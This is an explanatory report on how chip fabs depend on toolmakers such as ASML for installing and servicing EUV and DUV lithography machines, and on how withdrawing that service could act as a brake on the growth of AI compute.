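# Dependence on toolmakers' service engineers in chip manufacturing, and its use as a brake on AI compute

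## Chip-making tools and the people who service them

Fabs, the factories that make computer chips on silicon wafers, buy almost all their machines from specialist companies called toolmakers, the best known of which is the Dutch firm ASML. The toolmaker sends engineers to assemble the machine inside the fab, then supplies people, spare parts and software to keep it working for as long as it is in use, which can be thirty years. A chip maker that loses this help may be unable to add new machines and may gradually lose the use of those it has.

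The United States already exploits this dependence through its export controls on China, which cover parts and expertise as well as machines. Because the most advanced fabs make the chips used to train and run AI systems, the same dependence could also be used to slow the growth of AI.

### From bare wafer to finished chip

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, and a fab builds chips on it one layer at a time. According to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, each layer begins with deposition, in which a machine lays down a film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material. A second machine coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine then projects the layer's pattern from a master plate, called a mask, through optics that shrink the image onto the photoresist. Baking and developing fix the pattern. Reactive gases etch away the material not covered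 by the remaining photoresist, a beam of ions may alter the electrical properties of the silicon, and the fab strips off the photoresist before starting the next layer. Measuring machines check that each layer lines up with the one below and that the lines have the right width. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps and can take up to six months to finish.

A wafer passes through the same kinds of machine repeatedly, so a fab cannot work around the loss of any one kind. If all its etching machines stop, wafers pile up in front of them and the lithography machines soon have none to print.

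Five toolmakers hold 80–85% of the market for chip-making equipment, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report from the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks ASML first, with $27.5 billion of a $136.2 billion market, ahead of Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. The same five led the year before.

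| Step | What the machine does | Main toolmakers |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Lays a thin film on the wafer | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
| Coating and developing | Spreads the photoresist and later develops the printed pattern | Tokyo Electron |
| Lithography | Prints the pattern with light | ASML; Canon and Nikon, mainly for older chips |
| Etching | Removes material that the photoresist does not cover | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials |
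| Cleaning | Takes off residue between steps | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
| Measurement and inspection | Finds defects and misaligned layers | KLA; also Applied Materials, and ASML for checks on its own printing |

No single government has all the toolmakers under its own law. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA are American, and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* (CSIS, 2023) found that US companies were the only or dominant suppliers of several kinds of deposition, etching and measurement equipment, while Dutch and Japanese firms together had more than 99% of the market for the main lithography machines in 2019.

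### Why only ASML sells EUV machines

Lithography limits how small a chip's features can be. The smallest feature a machine can print, the critical dimension (CD), follows the Rayleigh criterion, CD = k₁ × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how much light the optics gather, and k₁ reflects refinements of the process. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 248 or 193 nanometres. The best of these keep a film of water between lens and wafer and reach an NA of 1.35, which makes λ/NA about 143 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, so the standard model has a λ/NA of about 41 nanometres, even though its NA is only 0.33.

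A fab can make up some of that difference by printing one layer in several DUV exposures, but this requires more masks and steps and creates more chances for error. EUV prints the finest layers in a single exposure. DUV machines still print most of a chip's layers, so a leading fab needs both kinds in working order.

ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, mainly because the technology took several decades and billions of dollars to develop, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. ASML introduced its present line of EUV machines in 2013 and shipped the first one fit for mass production in 2018. A new competitor would also need ASML's suppliers. Outside firms provide roughly 80% of what goes into its machines by cost, and one of them, the German company Carl Zeiss SMT, is the sole source of its lenses and mirrors.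 ASML has told investors that it could hardly stay in business if Zeiss stopped delivering. In China, an official 2015 roadmap called for domestically made DUV immersion machines (the kind with the film of water) by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. As of October 2025, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, no Chinese firm had produced a commercially viable machine of either type.

### From wafers to AI compute

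AI compute is the total processing power of the chips available for training and running AI systems. Two kinds of fab make chips for these systems. Logic fabs make processors, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), and memory fabs make the DRAM chips that manufacturers stack into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which passes data to the processor quickly. Packaging plants mount the processors and memory side by side, server makers build them into servers, and cloud companies and AI developers gather thousands of them in data centres. Sastry and colleagues stress how few companies operate at the bottlenecks in this supply chain. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced logic chips, and TSMC relies on ASML's EUV machines. Because a wafer spends months in the fab, problems with the machines take time to affect data centres.

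### Who works on a machine

The chip maker's own operators run wafers through the machines and respond to alarms. Its equipment engineers are each responsible for a group of machines. They plan the maintenance, do the routine work and decide when a machine can process wafers again. Some know the equipment well. ASML's training centres in the Netherlands and Taiwan teach customers' engineers as well as its own to find faults and maintain its machines.

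Field-service engineers, whom the toolmaker employs or contracts to install, repair and maintain its machines in the customer's fab, work beside them. The industry calls these engineers the first line. ASML's advertisement for a *Field Service Engineer* in Chandler, Arizona, lists twelve-hour shifts starting at seven in the morning or seven in the evening, three or four days a week, with more than half the time in the clean room. The engineer diagnoses and repairs faults, and escalates those that are too hard. Training starts with four weeks and may continue in blocks of two to seven weeks during the first year, possibly in Taiwan, Germany or the Netherlands.

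Hard problems go to a second line of specialists. ASML's advertisement *Technical Support Engineer*, for EUV machines in Phoenix, describes a job that involves taking over escalated faults, planning the order of steps in complicated repairs and monitoring machine data for signs of a coming breakdown. These specialists can go into the fab themselves when a repair is new or awkward. Behind them are ASML's global support groups and, as a last resort, the developers at the head office in Veldhoven. A good part of the second line therefore lives near the customer, and some support staff work for a single site. ASML's *Technical Support Generalist* advertises a place in a "One Team" for Intel's fabs in Chandler, with training on both DUV and EUV machines. To stop serving such a site, a toolmaker would have to stand down its own local employees as well as withhold parts and advice from abroad.

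ASML has around 10,000 people in customer support, out of a workforce of more than 44,000. That count includes applications specialists, who tune machines to a customer's production but do not repair them, so the number who could fix a broken machine is smaller. ASML does not publish it. In 2025, about a quarter of ASML's sales, €8.2 billion of €32.7 billion, came from service and from upgrades to machines already in the field. The figure combines the two, though a chip maker can do without an upgrade far more easily than without a repair. Yole Group's *Status of the Wafer Fab Equipment Industry 2026* forecasts that industry-wide sales of new wafer-processing machines will rise from $129 billion in 2025 to about $162 billion in 2026, and that service revenue will also grow as the number of machines in customers' fabs increases.

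### When a dependence becomes a chokepoint

Many industries depend on outside technicians, but this rarely gives a state power over them. A dependence that does is usually called a chokepoint. Wood (2026), in *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power*, defines one as a concentrated point through which wider systems must move, so that a disruption there does damage far beyond it. Edward Fishman, a former US sanctions official, put more weight on substitutes when he spoke to Diggle and Bartholomew (2025) for *How are the US and China weaponising the global economy?* He argued that a country with 90% of the world's clothing production would have little hold over its customers, because they could start making T-shirts within months. Replacing China's refined rare earths, a group of metals, would take many years. The textbook chapter *Global Supply Chains and Critical Infrastructure* makes the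 same point using US imports of coffee and bananas.

These accounts reduce to three conditions: a larger system needs the thing, few people or companies control it, and users cannot soon replace it. An EUV machine easily meets all three.

It is less clear whether the engineers who service EUV machines are also a chokepoint. Wood argues that a shortage of skilled workers slows growth and raises costs, but becomes a chokepoint only where the skills are concentrated in one node whose failure blocks a larger system. EUV service seems to fit this definition, because one company trains the engineers and also holds the procedures, parts and software. Engineers also carry some of the knowledge in their heads. To keep the PAS 5500, a lithography machine from the early 1990s, in use until at least 2035, ASML has had to recover lost documentation and reverse-engineer components as experienced engineers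 retired. But the reverse engineering worked, which suggests that lost knowledge can be rebuilt, although in this case the original maker did it, on old technology and without time pressure.

The third condition is therefore the doubtful one. It depends less on whether a fab could replace the toolmaker's service with its own or another company's than on how long that would take, which is called the substitution time. A fab whose engineers have worked alongside the toolmaker's staff for years has an advantage over one that has just opened.

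A fab also depends on the toolmaker to turn a delivered machine into a working one. This installation dependence governs growth in capacity. An EUV machine delivered for a new production line, for example, can't print anything until ASML's engineers have assembled, aligned and tested it. Without them, the chip maker's older lines carry on as before, but it loses the extra output it had planned. Even with full help, a new line takes time to supply the market. heise online's *Lithography systems* estimates that more than a year passes between the delivery of a lithography machine and the arrival in shops of chips from the new line. Fabs have many machines to install. ASML expects them to add capacity for about 780,000 more wafers a month each year until 2030, much of it in the advanced logic and memory that AI uses.

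Upkeep dependence is a fab's need for the toolmaker to keep its existing machines within specification, and it affects current production. If an EUV machine that has run well for three years drifts out of specification and needs a part and a repair procedure that only ASML has, the chip maker loses output it already had. The losses mount fast because the current standard EUV machine can process 220 wafers an hour. ASML puts the cost of a stopped machine at thousands of euros a minute, and at €2,000 a minute, one day costs almost €2.9 million. Chip makers therefore care a great deal about uptime, the share of time in which a machine is fit to process wafers.

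It is harder to say how quickly uptime would fall without the toolmaker. The House Select Committee on the CCP concludes that chip makers cut off from the toolmakers could not keep their present lines "commercially competitive". This is a weaker claim than saying the lines would stop. An uncompetitive fab can still turn out chips for years, particularly if a government covers its losses or its buyers have no other supplier, as is often the case for buyers of AI chips.

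A service withdrawal is when a toolmaker stops providing a customer with some or all of its staff, parts, software and remote help. Export controls on China have already led to some withdrawals, with the aim of holding one country back. A service brake would use withdrawals, or a standing power to order them, to slow the growth of AI compute, perhaps in every country at once, and so would affect the toolmakers' best customers. It might work because service engineers must be present to start the machines and keep them in order. Stopping installation would limit future chip output without reducing current output. Stopping upkeep would also reduce current output, including chips for phones, cars and hospitals that have nothing to do with AI.

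## Installing a machine and keeping it running

A large crew takes several months to install an EUV machine. A smaller crew then works in shifts to keep it running for as long as it is in use. Some parts wear out within weeks, and others fail without warning.

### Installing an EUV machine

Installation begins with the building, because an EUV machine occupies two floors. The scanner, which moves the mask and the wafer through the light, stands in the clean room. The amplifiers of the laser that powers the light source stand on the floor below, as shown in Fomenkov's *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (2019). A visitor to ASML's factory that year, writing for EUV Litho, found the laser much larger than the scanner.

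The fab also has to supply a great deal of power, water and ventilation. Stoeldraijer (2009) described the cabins in which ASML assembled its first EUV machines. Each had a megawatt of electrical power, 52 cubic metres of cooling water an hour and extraction for 12,000 cubic metres of air an hour, and the cabins shared a 13-ton crane. These figures are old and come from ASML's own factory, but a customer's fab needs the same kinds of supply. Installing them is probably the one stage that a chip maker and its building contractors can largely carry out themselves, working to ASML's specifications.

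The newest machines, which ASML calls High-NA, need more room. To house them, Intel spent more than $3 billion extending its research fab in Hillsboro, Oregon, adding about 25,000 square metres of clean room. The name refers to their numerical aperture, which is 0.55 instead of 0.33 and reduces λ/NA from about 41 to about 25 nanometres. They cost roughly $400 million each, twice as much as the original EUV machines, according to Reuters' *ASML says next-gen EUV tools ready to mass-produce chips* (2026).

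A standard EUV machine fills three Boeing 747 cargo planes, as Raaijmakers notes in *Doing nothing is not an option*, and ASML's designers have to plan for shipping from the first sketch. ASML used to assemble each complete machine in Veldhoven, test it, take it apart and ship the pieces. For Intel's first High-NA machine, it tested the modules separately, shipped them straight to Oregon and put them together there for the first time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel completes assembly of first commercial High-NA EUV chipmaking tool*.

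By 2022 ASML was already using what it called fast shipment. It skipped some factory tests and left final testing and formal acceptance to the customer's site, so that the chip maker could start production sooner, according to eeNews Europe's *ASML sees fast shipments of chip equipment hit results* (2022). In 2026 its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that the company could cut testing further and still maintain quality, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. Any fault that the skipped tests would have caught now turns up in the customer's clean room, where ASML's engineers have to deal with it. Chip makers have therefore probably come to depend more on those engineers during installation as ASML has tried to keep up with demand.

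Assembly needs the most people. Intel's first High-NA machine, a development model called the EXE:5000, weighs more than 150 tonnes. It came in more than 250 crates (Tom's Hardware counted 350) inside 43 freight containers, which several cargo planes flew to Seattle and 20 trucks carried on to Oregon. Engineers install any lithography machine in the order given in ASML's advertisement for a DUV field-service engineer. They unload the components, inspect them for damage, assemble them, align them and test the result.

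| Intel's first High-NA machine | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Crates | More than 250 |
| Freight containers | 43 |
| Trucks from Seattle to Oregon | 20 |
| Weight | More than 150 tonnes |
| Installation crew | 250 engineers from ASML and Intel |
| Expected installation time | About six months |
| Actual time from delivery to end of assembly | Just under five months |

The estimate of 250 engineers and six months comes from Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever*, which expected calibration to take additional time. The site's later article on the same machine gave six months for installation and calibration together, so the estimate was evidently loose. Assembly went a little faster than planned. ASML delivered the machine in December 2023, and the crew finished just under five months later, according to All About Industries' *High-NA-EUV facility set up in 5 months*.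 Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* repeats the same figures for the later production model, the EXE:5200B, and attributes them to Intel. They may be the older estimate carried over.

Even so, the figures give a rough upper limit on the labour. If all 250 people had worked full time for five months, the job would have taken about 104 person-years. The true number must be lower, since specialists come and go and some of the crew worked for Intel. In 2024 ASML planned to deliver 20 High-NA machines a year by 2028. At the upper limit, installing that many would occupy about 2,100 people full time, a fifth of ASML's customer-support staff, not counting work on standard EUV and DUV machines.

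The German company TRUMPF makes the carbon dioxide laser that powers the light source in ASML's machines, and TRUMPF's own technicians install it. Martin Sauter, who heads TRUMPF's service business for these lasers, told Schilling in *The reliability of our products is crucial* that a network of over 500 employees handles this work, and that installing the laser without error prevents later breakdowns.

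### Making light and matching machines

Once the modules are in place, the engineers pump the air out, because air, like almost every material, absorbs EUV light. They then start the light source. A droplet generator melts tin, forces it through a fine nozzle with pressurised gas and vibrates the jet so that it breaks into droplets. In the design Fomenkov described, each droplet was about 27 micrometres wide, roughly a third of the width of a human hair, and travelled at 80 metres a second. A first laser pulse spreads the droplet into a wider target. A second, much stronger pulse turns the target into plasma, which gives off EUV light.

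The latest commercial EUV sources make light by hitting tin droplets with two laser pulses each, 60,000 times a second. A curved mirror called the collector gathers the light and focuses it where the scanner's optics begin. To start the source, engineers have to align and synchronize the droplets, both laser pulses and the mirror, and keep them that way. On older machines they did part of this by hand. ASML eliminated manual adjustment of the laser beam with the NXE:3400C, a standard EUV model that it began shipping in 2019.

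Next the engineers calibrate the optics, the sensors and the stages (the moving tables that carry the wafer and the mask), first coarsely and then finely. In its laboratory in Veldhoven, ASML printed lines 10 nanometres wide with a High-NA machine after only coarse calibration, before the machine met its full specification.

A machine that prints well by itself may still be useless to a fab. A chip maker often prints one layer on one scanner and the next on another, so a new scanner has to place its patterns where the neighbouring machines would have. Engineers call the error in laying one pattern over another the overlay, and the error that remains between two different machines the matched machine overlay. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) reports that ASML's limit on this second error was 1.1 nanometres for the NXE:3600D, a standard EUV machine. The limit for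 its successor, the NXE:3800E, is 0.9 nanometres.

ASML measures this error in its factory and again after installation. The best results Maas and colleagues reported from either place were between 0.6 and 0.8 nanometres, so in the best cases the installers recovered nearly all of the factory's accuracy after the machine was shipped overseas. Each chip maker's set of scanners is different, so the last part of the matching has to happen on site.

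Installation ends with an acceptance test, in which the customer checks, under conditions like those of real production, that the machine meets the contract for performance, accuracy and speed (van Gerven, 2025, *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML's EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner*). For the EXE:5200B, Intel's test required 175 wafers an hour and an overlay of 0.7 nanometres, and Intel completed it in December 2025. ASML had shipped the first machine of that type by July, and Bits&Chips' *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* reported that it was almost certainly for Intel, which would make it about five months from arrival to acceptance. But van Gerven's later article says the memory maker SK Hynix started its installation first, so the interval is uncertain.

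A machine may not be ready for production when the chip maker accepts it. According to van Gerven (2026), in *ASML's high-NA EUV tech shifts from R&D to production qualification phase*, an accepted High-NA machine could still stop for long stretches while engineers adjusted or repaired it, which made production trials impossible. In February 2026 Reuters reported that chip makers would need another two to three years of testing and development to get the machines fully working in their production lines. Intel has moved faster on some layers. In September 2026, more than two and a half years after the first machine reached Oregon, ASML (2026) and Intel announced that Intel was using High-NA machines in volume production for selected layers of some of its processors.

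### What wears out

The light source causes most of the routine work on an EUV machine. It makes light by exploding molten metal near a precision mirror, and some of the metal lands on the mirror.

The droplet generator used to be one of the main reasons for stopping the machine. In 2014 it lasted around 100 hours, so engineers had to replace it about every four days. By 2019 it lasted over 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, according to WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019). The tin also runs out, and on the machines of that time someone had to power down the source to refill it. The NXE:3400C takes solid bars of tin while it runs, without losing its vacuum.

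The collector mirror, 650 millimetres across, ages in a more predictable way. The plasma throws out fast tin ions, tin vapour and tiny particles. ASML fills the vessel with thin hydrogen, at about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure, which slows the ions down and carries vapour away from the mirror. Hydrogen atoms also react with tin that has already settled on the mirror and turn it into a gas, which the pumps then remove:

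Sn (solid) + 4H (gas) → SnH₄ (gas)

This cleaning is incomplete, so the mirror gradually loses reflectivity. In 2019 it lost about 0.15% per billion pulses, which at 50,000 pulses a second meant a 10% loss in about 15 days. By 2021 the same loss took 200 billion pulses, or 46 days at the same rate, according to an ASML talk summarised in Chen's *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*. Today's sources fire faster. At 60,000 pulses a second, a 10% loss would take about 39 days if the wear per pulse has not changed since 2021, though ASML has very likely improved the mirror again.

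A dirty collector mirror slows a scanner down before anyone has to stop it. The photoresist needs a fixed dose of light, so when the mirror reflects less, the scanner must expose each wafer for longer. ASML therefore specifies the NXE:3800E's speed of 220 wafers an hour for a clean collector. If a fab could not replace its collectors, its output would fall week by week.

The time needed to replace the mirror depends on the machine's design and on the engineers' practice. In the mid-2010s it could take a week, because engineers had to take apart much of the machine to reach the mirror. By 2019 it took a little over a day, and ASML was aiming for less than eight hours on the NXE:3400C, which has doors that give access to the mirror. Cutress (2019), in *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*, gave 8 to 10 hours for the new design, compared with 48 for the old.

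If a fab changes the mirror whenever it has lost 10% of its reflectivity, a 15-day life and a 24-hour swap would take up about 6% of the machine's time. With a 46-day life and an eight-hour swap, that falls to 0.7%. Much of the improvement in EUV machines over those years came from parts that last longer and are easier for engineers to reach.

The drive laser rarely fails. Sauter puts its availability at over 99% and describes the service on it as prevention rather than repair. ASML's staff, trained by TRUMPF, do over 95% of the service work on the lasers. TRUMPF's specialists do the rest, and they respond to requests for help by telephone within 30 minutes. Spare parts and tools for the laser are kept on site.

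The stages that move the wafer and mask take heavy use. ASML rates the NXE:3800E at 220 wafers an hour with 96 exposures on each, or about 21,000 exposures an hour and nearly six a second. The wafer and mask must sweep past the light in step for each exposure, then stop and change direction before the next. Before shipping that model, ASML ran its top module through more than 50 million cycles at the new, higher acceleration without trouble. If one cycle corresponds to one exposure, that is about 14 weeks of production at full speed, which is a good test but a small part of a machine's working life.

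DUV machines get their light from an excimer laser, which sends an electric discharge through a gas mixture containing fluorine, so they have no tin or collector. The gas degrades with use and the discharge erodes the electrodes, so engineers refresh the gas regularly and replace the laser's discharge chamber at predictable intervals. The technology is decades old, and most fabs have long experience with it. In 2019, EUV machines were available 70% to 85% of the time, while WikiChip Fuse put DUV availability at 95%.

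All of these parts wear at a rate that engineers can track, so they can order replacements in advance and fit them when the fab can best spare the machine. Other faults come without warning. A sensor drifts, a valve sticks, a particle lands in the wrong place, or the machine stops for no known reason. A lithography machine has more than 100,000 sensors and actuators (devices that move or adjust something), which give engineers plenty of data but also many possible sources of a fault. ASML calls unexpected stops unscheduled downs, and uses the data to predict as many as it can so that the repairs can be scheduled. It also stores spare parts near its customers' machines, and ASML's *Customer support* reports that it meets more than 99% of parts requests within 24 hours.

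### A shift in Arizona

ASML's *Our business strategy* profiles Edison Alameda, a second-line support engineer for EUV machines in Chandler, Arizona. His day begins at 7 a.m. with the pass-down report, in which the night team lists the customer's problems from the last twelve hours and what it did about them. A repair can easily outlast a shift, so the report has to let the next team take over partway through. Alameda then reviews the open problems with the first-line engineers, decides with them which are most urgent, and assigns each to someone with the right skills.

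By eight Alameda is preparing for a meeting with the customer. He has slides showing the data, the plan and the result he expects. Sometimes he has to ask for more time on a machine, and the chip maker decides whether to grant it. The machine prints nothing while engineers have it open, so he asks only when he can justify the request with evidence. According to the profile, emotions can run high when a machine is down.

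During a repair, first-line engineers work at the machine in the clean room while Alameda reads the machine's data from elsewhere and coordinates their work. If they get stuck, second-line engineers step in, each specializing in one or more modules. Alameda's field is positioning, which covers the wafer and mask stages. He is also responsible for planned maintenance.

Alameda's team resolves about 95% of problems locally, and he turns to ASML's regional support network for the rest. The figure comes from a company profile that doesn't define "problem" or "locally", and it must include many small faults. "Locally" means by ASML's own people in Arizona, so the figure doesn't show that Intel, or any other chip maker, could have solved 95% of the problems without them. The second line stays current through weekly sessions where engineers share what they have learned, and through colleagues in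 Taiwan, South Korea and Europe who may have seen the same fault before.

### Uptime

Chip makers judge all this work by uptime, which the industry also calls availability. In its simplest form it depends on two averages:

uptime = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

MTBF (mean time between failures) is the average number of hours a machine runs before it stops. MTTR (mean time to repair) is the average number of hours before it runs again, including any time spent waiting for a part or the right person.

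If a machine runs for 200 hours between failures and skilled engineers take an average of 10 hours to repair it, its uptime is 200/210, or about 95%. If less skilled staff take 100 hours, uptime falls to 200/300, or about 67%. The machine still runs for 200 hours between failures, but the fab loses around 2,500 more hours of production a year, or 104 days. If the less skilled staff also leave faults half repaired, so that the machine fails every 100 hours, uptime falls to 50%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured repair times for an EUV machine with and without its maker's help.

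A few hard faults can also greatly raise the mean repair time. Suppose that 95 repairs in 100 take 10 hours, and that the other five take 500 hours because nobody on site understands the fault. The mean repair time is then 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 500, or 34.5 hours, and uptime drops to about 85%. The five hard repairs account for more than 70% of the lost time. Much of the value of ASML's second line, and of the people behind it, therefore comes from fixing a small number of faults. A fab that learned to do most repairs itself could still lose a lot of production to the few it could not do.

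The formula leaves out planned stops, which matter a lot for EUV machines. In late 2019 ASML put average uptime at about 75%, but Cutress reported that upgrades accounted for around ten percentage points of the downtime, and that customers who put them off reached about 85%. A fab without its toolmaker would avoid that downtime, at least at first, because nobody would be upgrading its machines.

Reported availability has risen since then. In mid-2021, individual standard EUV machines were available 75% to 95% of the time, according to Chen's summary of the ASML talk. ASML had aimed to get them above 95% and so overtake DUV machines.

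The availability of high-NA machines is rising in the same way, a few years later. Reuters reported about 80% in February 2026. By July it had reached 84%, and ASML was aiming for 90% in the last quarter of the year and 93% later (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*). At 84%, a machine is down for about 11 minutes for every hour it runs, and at 93% for about four and a half. To reach 93%, ASML has to remove more than half of the present downtime. It is trying to cut the time lost to planned stops and unusually long interruptions, and is applying the diagnostic and maintenance methods it learned on its standard machines.

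Four customers had only ten High-NA machines between them as of September, so a few bad weeks on one machine can move average availability by several points. Intel says the availability of its High-NA machines meets its expectations, but those expectations may well be below 93% while it is still learning to use them.

### What an hour's stop costs

At €2,000 a minute, the low end of ASML's estimate for a stopped machine, an hour of downtime costs €120,000 and a 100-hour failure costs €12 million.

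A rough check suggests that the estimate of €120,000 for an hour's stop is reasonable. ASML (2026) has raised the speed of its NXE:3800E from 220 to 230 wafers an hour, so an hour's stop loses up to 230 passes of a wafer through the machine. An advanced wafer needs many passes. TSMC's 5-nanometre process of 2019–20 used EUV for 14 layers, according to the visitor for EUV Litho, so 230 passes would cover all the EUV work on about 16 finished wafers. The estimate therefore comes to about €7,500 a wafer, which is believable for advanced chips.

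The real loss can be smaller for two reasons. First, machines seldom reach their rated speed over a whole day. Maas and colleagues reported that the best weekly average of any standard EUV machine first passed 2,900 wafers a day in June 2022, about three quarters of what its rated 160 an hour would give. Second, if the fab's other scanners have time to spare, they can work through the queue, and the fab loses little more than the price of the repair. Fabs that make AI chips have had hardly any time to spare in 2026, so an hour lost on one of their EUV machines is probably lost for good.

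### What fabs already do themselves

Chip makers control the service schedule, and nobody opens a machine without their agreement. The toolmaker also expects the chip maker's engineers to handle the routine work. The duties in ASML's advertisement for a DUV field-service engineer include training customers in the "use and routine maintenance" of the equipment, advising them on how to correct malfunctions and passing on know-how. Customers can also download documents, training courses and some software tools from an ASML website.

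| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Building, power, cooling water, ventilation | Chip maker and its contractors |
| Assembling, starting and aligning an EUV machine | ASML, with TRUMPF for the drive laser and some help from the chip maker |
| Acceptance test | Chip maker checks the result; ASML has to meet the contract |
| Alarms, routine maintenance, simple malfunctions | Chip maker, with training from ASML |
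| Planned maintenance of EUV machines | ASML, in time that the chip maker grants |
| Service on the EUV drive laser | ASML for over 95% of it, TRUMPF for the rest |
| Hard faults | ASML's second line, then its regional support network |
| Moving a machine to another place | ASML's installation engineers |

The split of work between the chip maker and the toolmaker depends on the machine. The chip maker's engineers can do much of the work on DUV scanners because the machines are older and their faults are better known. The toolmaker's share is much larger on EUV scanners. Sauter divides the work of maintaining the drive laser between ASML and TRUMPF and mentions no role for the chip maker.

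Customers can do more of the work themselves on some other equipment. TRUMPF also makes the generators that power the plasma in wafer-coating machines. When one fails, the customer replaces it and sends the faulty one to a TRUMPF service centre, which returns it in as-new condition. The customer doesn't need a visiting engineer, but does need a supplier willing to repair the generator or sell another.

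A chip maker cannot send an EUV machine away for service, because it is too large and much of its accuracy comes from adjustments engineers made where it stands. Even when a chip maker only wants to move a lithography machine it already owns, ASML sends its own installation engineers and rents out the tooling for the job.

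## Remote support and remote shutdown

Some of the help that keeps an EUV machine running comes over a network. Mark Liu, then chairman of the chip maker TSMC, told CNN in 2022 that the company's fabs depend on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States, according to The Register's *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024). It helps to separate what passes over such a connection into four kinds, which people often treat as one.

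| | What passes over the connection | Who has to agree | What still needs people in the fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote diagnosis | Sensor readings and error logs, going out | The chip maker, which runs the fab's network | The repair |
| Remote guidance | Speech, pictures and instructions, going both ways | The chip maker, and the specialists who give the advice | All the physical work |
| Software updates and licences | New software, or permission to use it, coming in | The toolmaker, which issues them, and the chip maker, which gives up time on the machine | Checking that the machine still prints within specification |
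| Remote disabling | A command or an altered update, coming in | Possibly only the toolmaker, if the connection is already open | Nothing, to stop the machine; perhaps engineers, to restart it |

### Diagnosis, guidance and software

Remote diagnosis lets a specialist in Veldhoven compare one scanner's readings with those from scanners in other countries. It works only for faults that a sensor picks up. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer who felt a barely perceptible warp in a cooling hose. If the hose had burst, the whole machine would have stopped at once.

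In remote guidance, a specialist elsewhere advises the person working on the machine. This saves the specialist a flight, but the person at the machine has to know enough to follow the advice. If ASML sent its staff home but kept providing remote guidance, the chip maker's engineers could attempt repairs under instruction. If it ended remote support instead, ASML's staff on site would lose the colleagues they consult on the hardest faults.

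Both kinds of help require the chip maker to let information out of the fab, and some of that information is valuable. The settings for each layer and the share of good chips per wafer are among its most closely guarded secrets. ASML says that it cannot access customers' proprietary data, according to a Bloomberg article that TechCentral republished in May 2024. That statement does not specify which machine readings ASML does see. According to the same article, some customers, including TSMC, have joint service contracts, under which they do part of the routine maintenance and can access their own machines' systems.

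Software gives the toolmaker a different kind of control. If ASML stopped sending updates, a scanner would keep printing with the version it had, but the chip maker would miss corrections and improvements, and a new part might eventually need newer software. An expiring licence can have a stronger effect. A licence is permission to use a program or one of its functions, often in the form of a digital key. A toolmaker that issued keys for a month at a time could stop a machine by not renewing its key. However, the 2024 and 2026 reports on ASML's EUV machines don't describe any such key.

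### Running a machine disconnected

A scanner can print wafers without an outside network connection, because the computers that control it are in the fab. A chip maker might keep it off outside networks to protect its secrets or to keep out malicious software. In August 2018 a virus got into TSMC's network with a newly installed machine and disrupted production at several fabs. A chip maker might also keep a scanner offline for fear that the toolmaker, or someone posing as the toolmaker, would use the connection to stop it.

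How much production the fab loses depends on whether specialists can still come in person. Take the earlier illustration, in which a machine runs for 200 hours between failures and repairs take 10 hours, for an uptime of about 95%. Suppose that five repairs in 100 need a specialist who used to help over the connection and now needs three days to get there. The mean repair time rises to 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 82, or 13.6 hours, and uptime falls to about 94%. The fab loses about six days of production a year. That is a real loss, but a chip maker worried about sabotage might well accept it. The fall in uptime is much smaller than the ten-point drop in the earlier example, where nobody who understood the hard faults came.

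Losing remote access weakens warnings of coming breakdowns less than one might expect, because ASML's on-site engineers can still read a machine's data inside the fab. However, they can't compare it with data from other fabs unless the chip maker lets them take the data out of the fab.

### The reported ability to disable machines in Taiwan

On 21 May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the world's most advanced chip-making machines if China invaded Taiwan (*ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan*, Bloomberg Law, 2024). Two of them said US officials had privately raised the danger of an invasion with Dutch and Taiwanese officials. Two others said the Dutch government had met ASML about the threat, and that ASML had reassured officials that it could disable the machines remotely. The Netherlands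 had also run simulations of an invasion.

According to these sources, the shutoff covers ASML's EUV machines. They said ASML could force a shutdown during the regular servicing and updates that the machines need, and that the machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts.

No company or government named in the report confirmed it. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and the White House and the US defence and commerce departments did not reply. ASML told The Register only that its equipment needs a lot of maintenance. Two days later a Taiwanese lawmaker asked the new technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, about the report, and Wu answered that "it can be done". But Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024) shows that he was talking about any machine in any industry that is connected to the internet, and did not describe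 anything ASML had built.

Liu had told CNN that an invasion would leave TSMC's fabs "non-operable" because they depend on the outside world. Some readers took this as a hint at a remote shutdown switch, but that dependence would be enough to stop the fabs without one.

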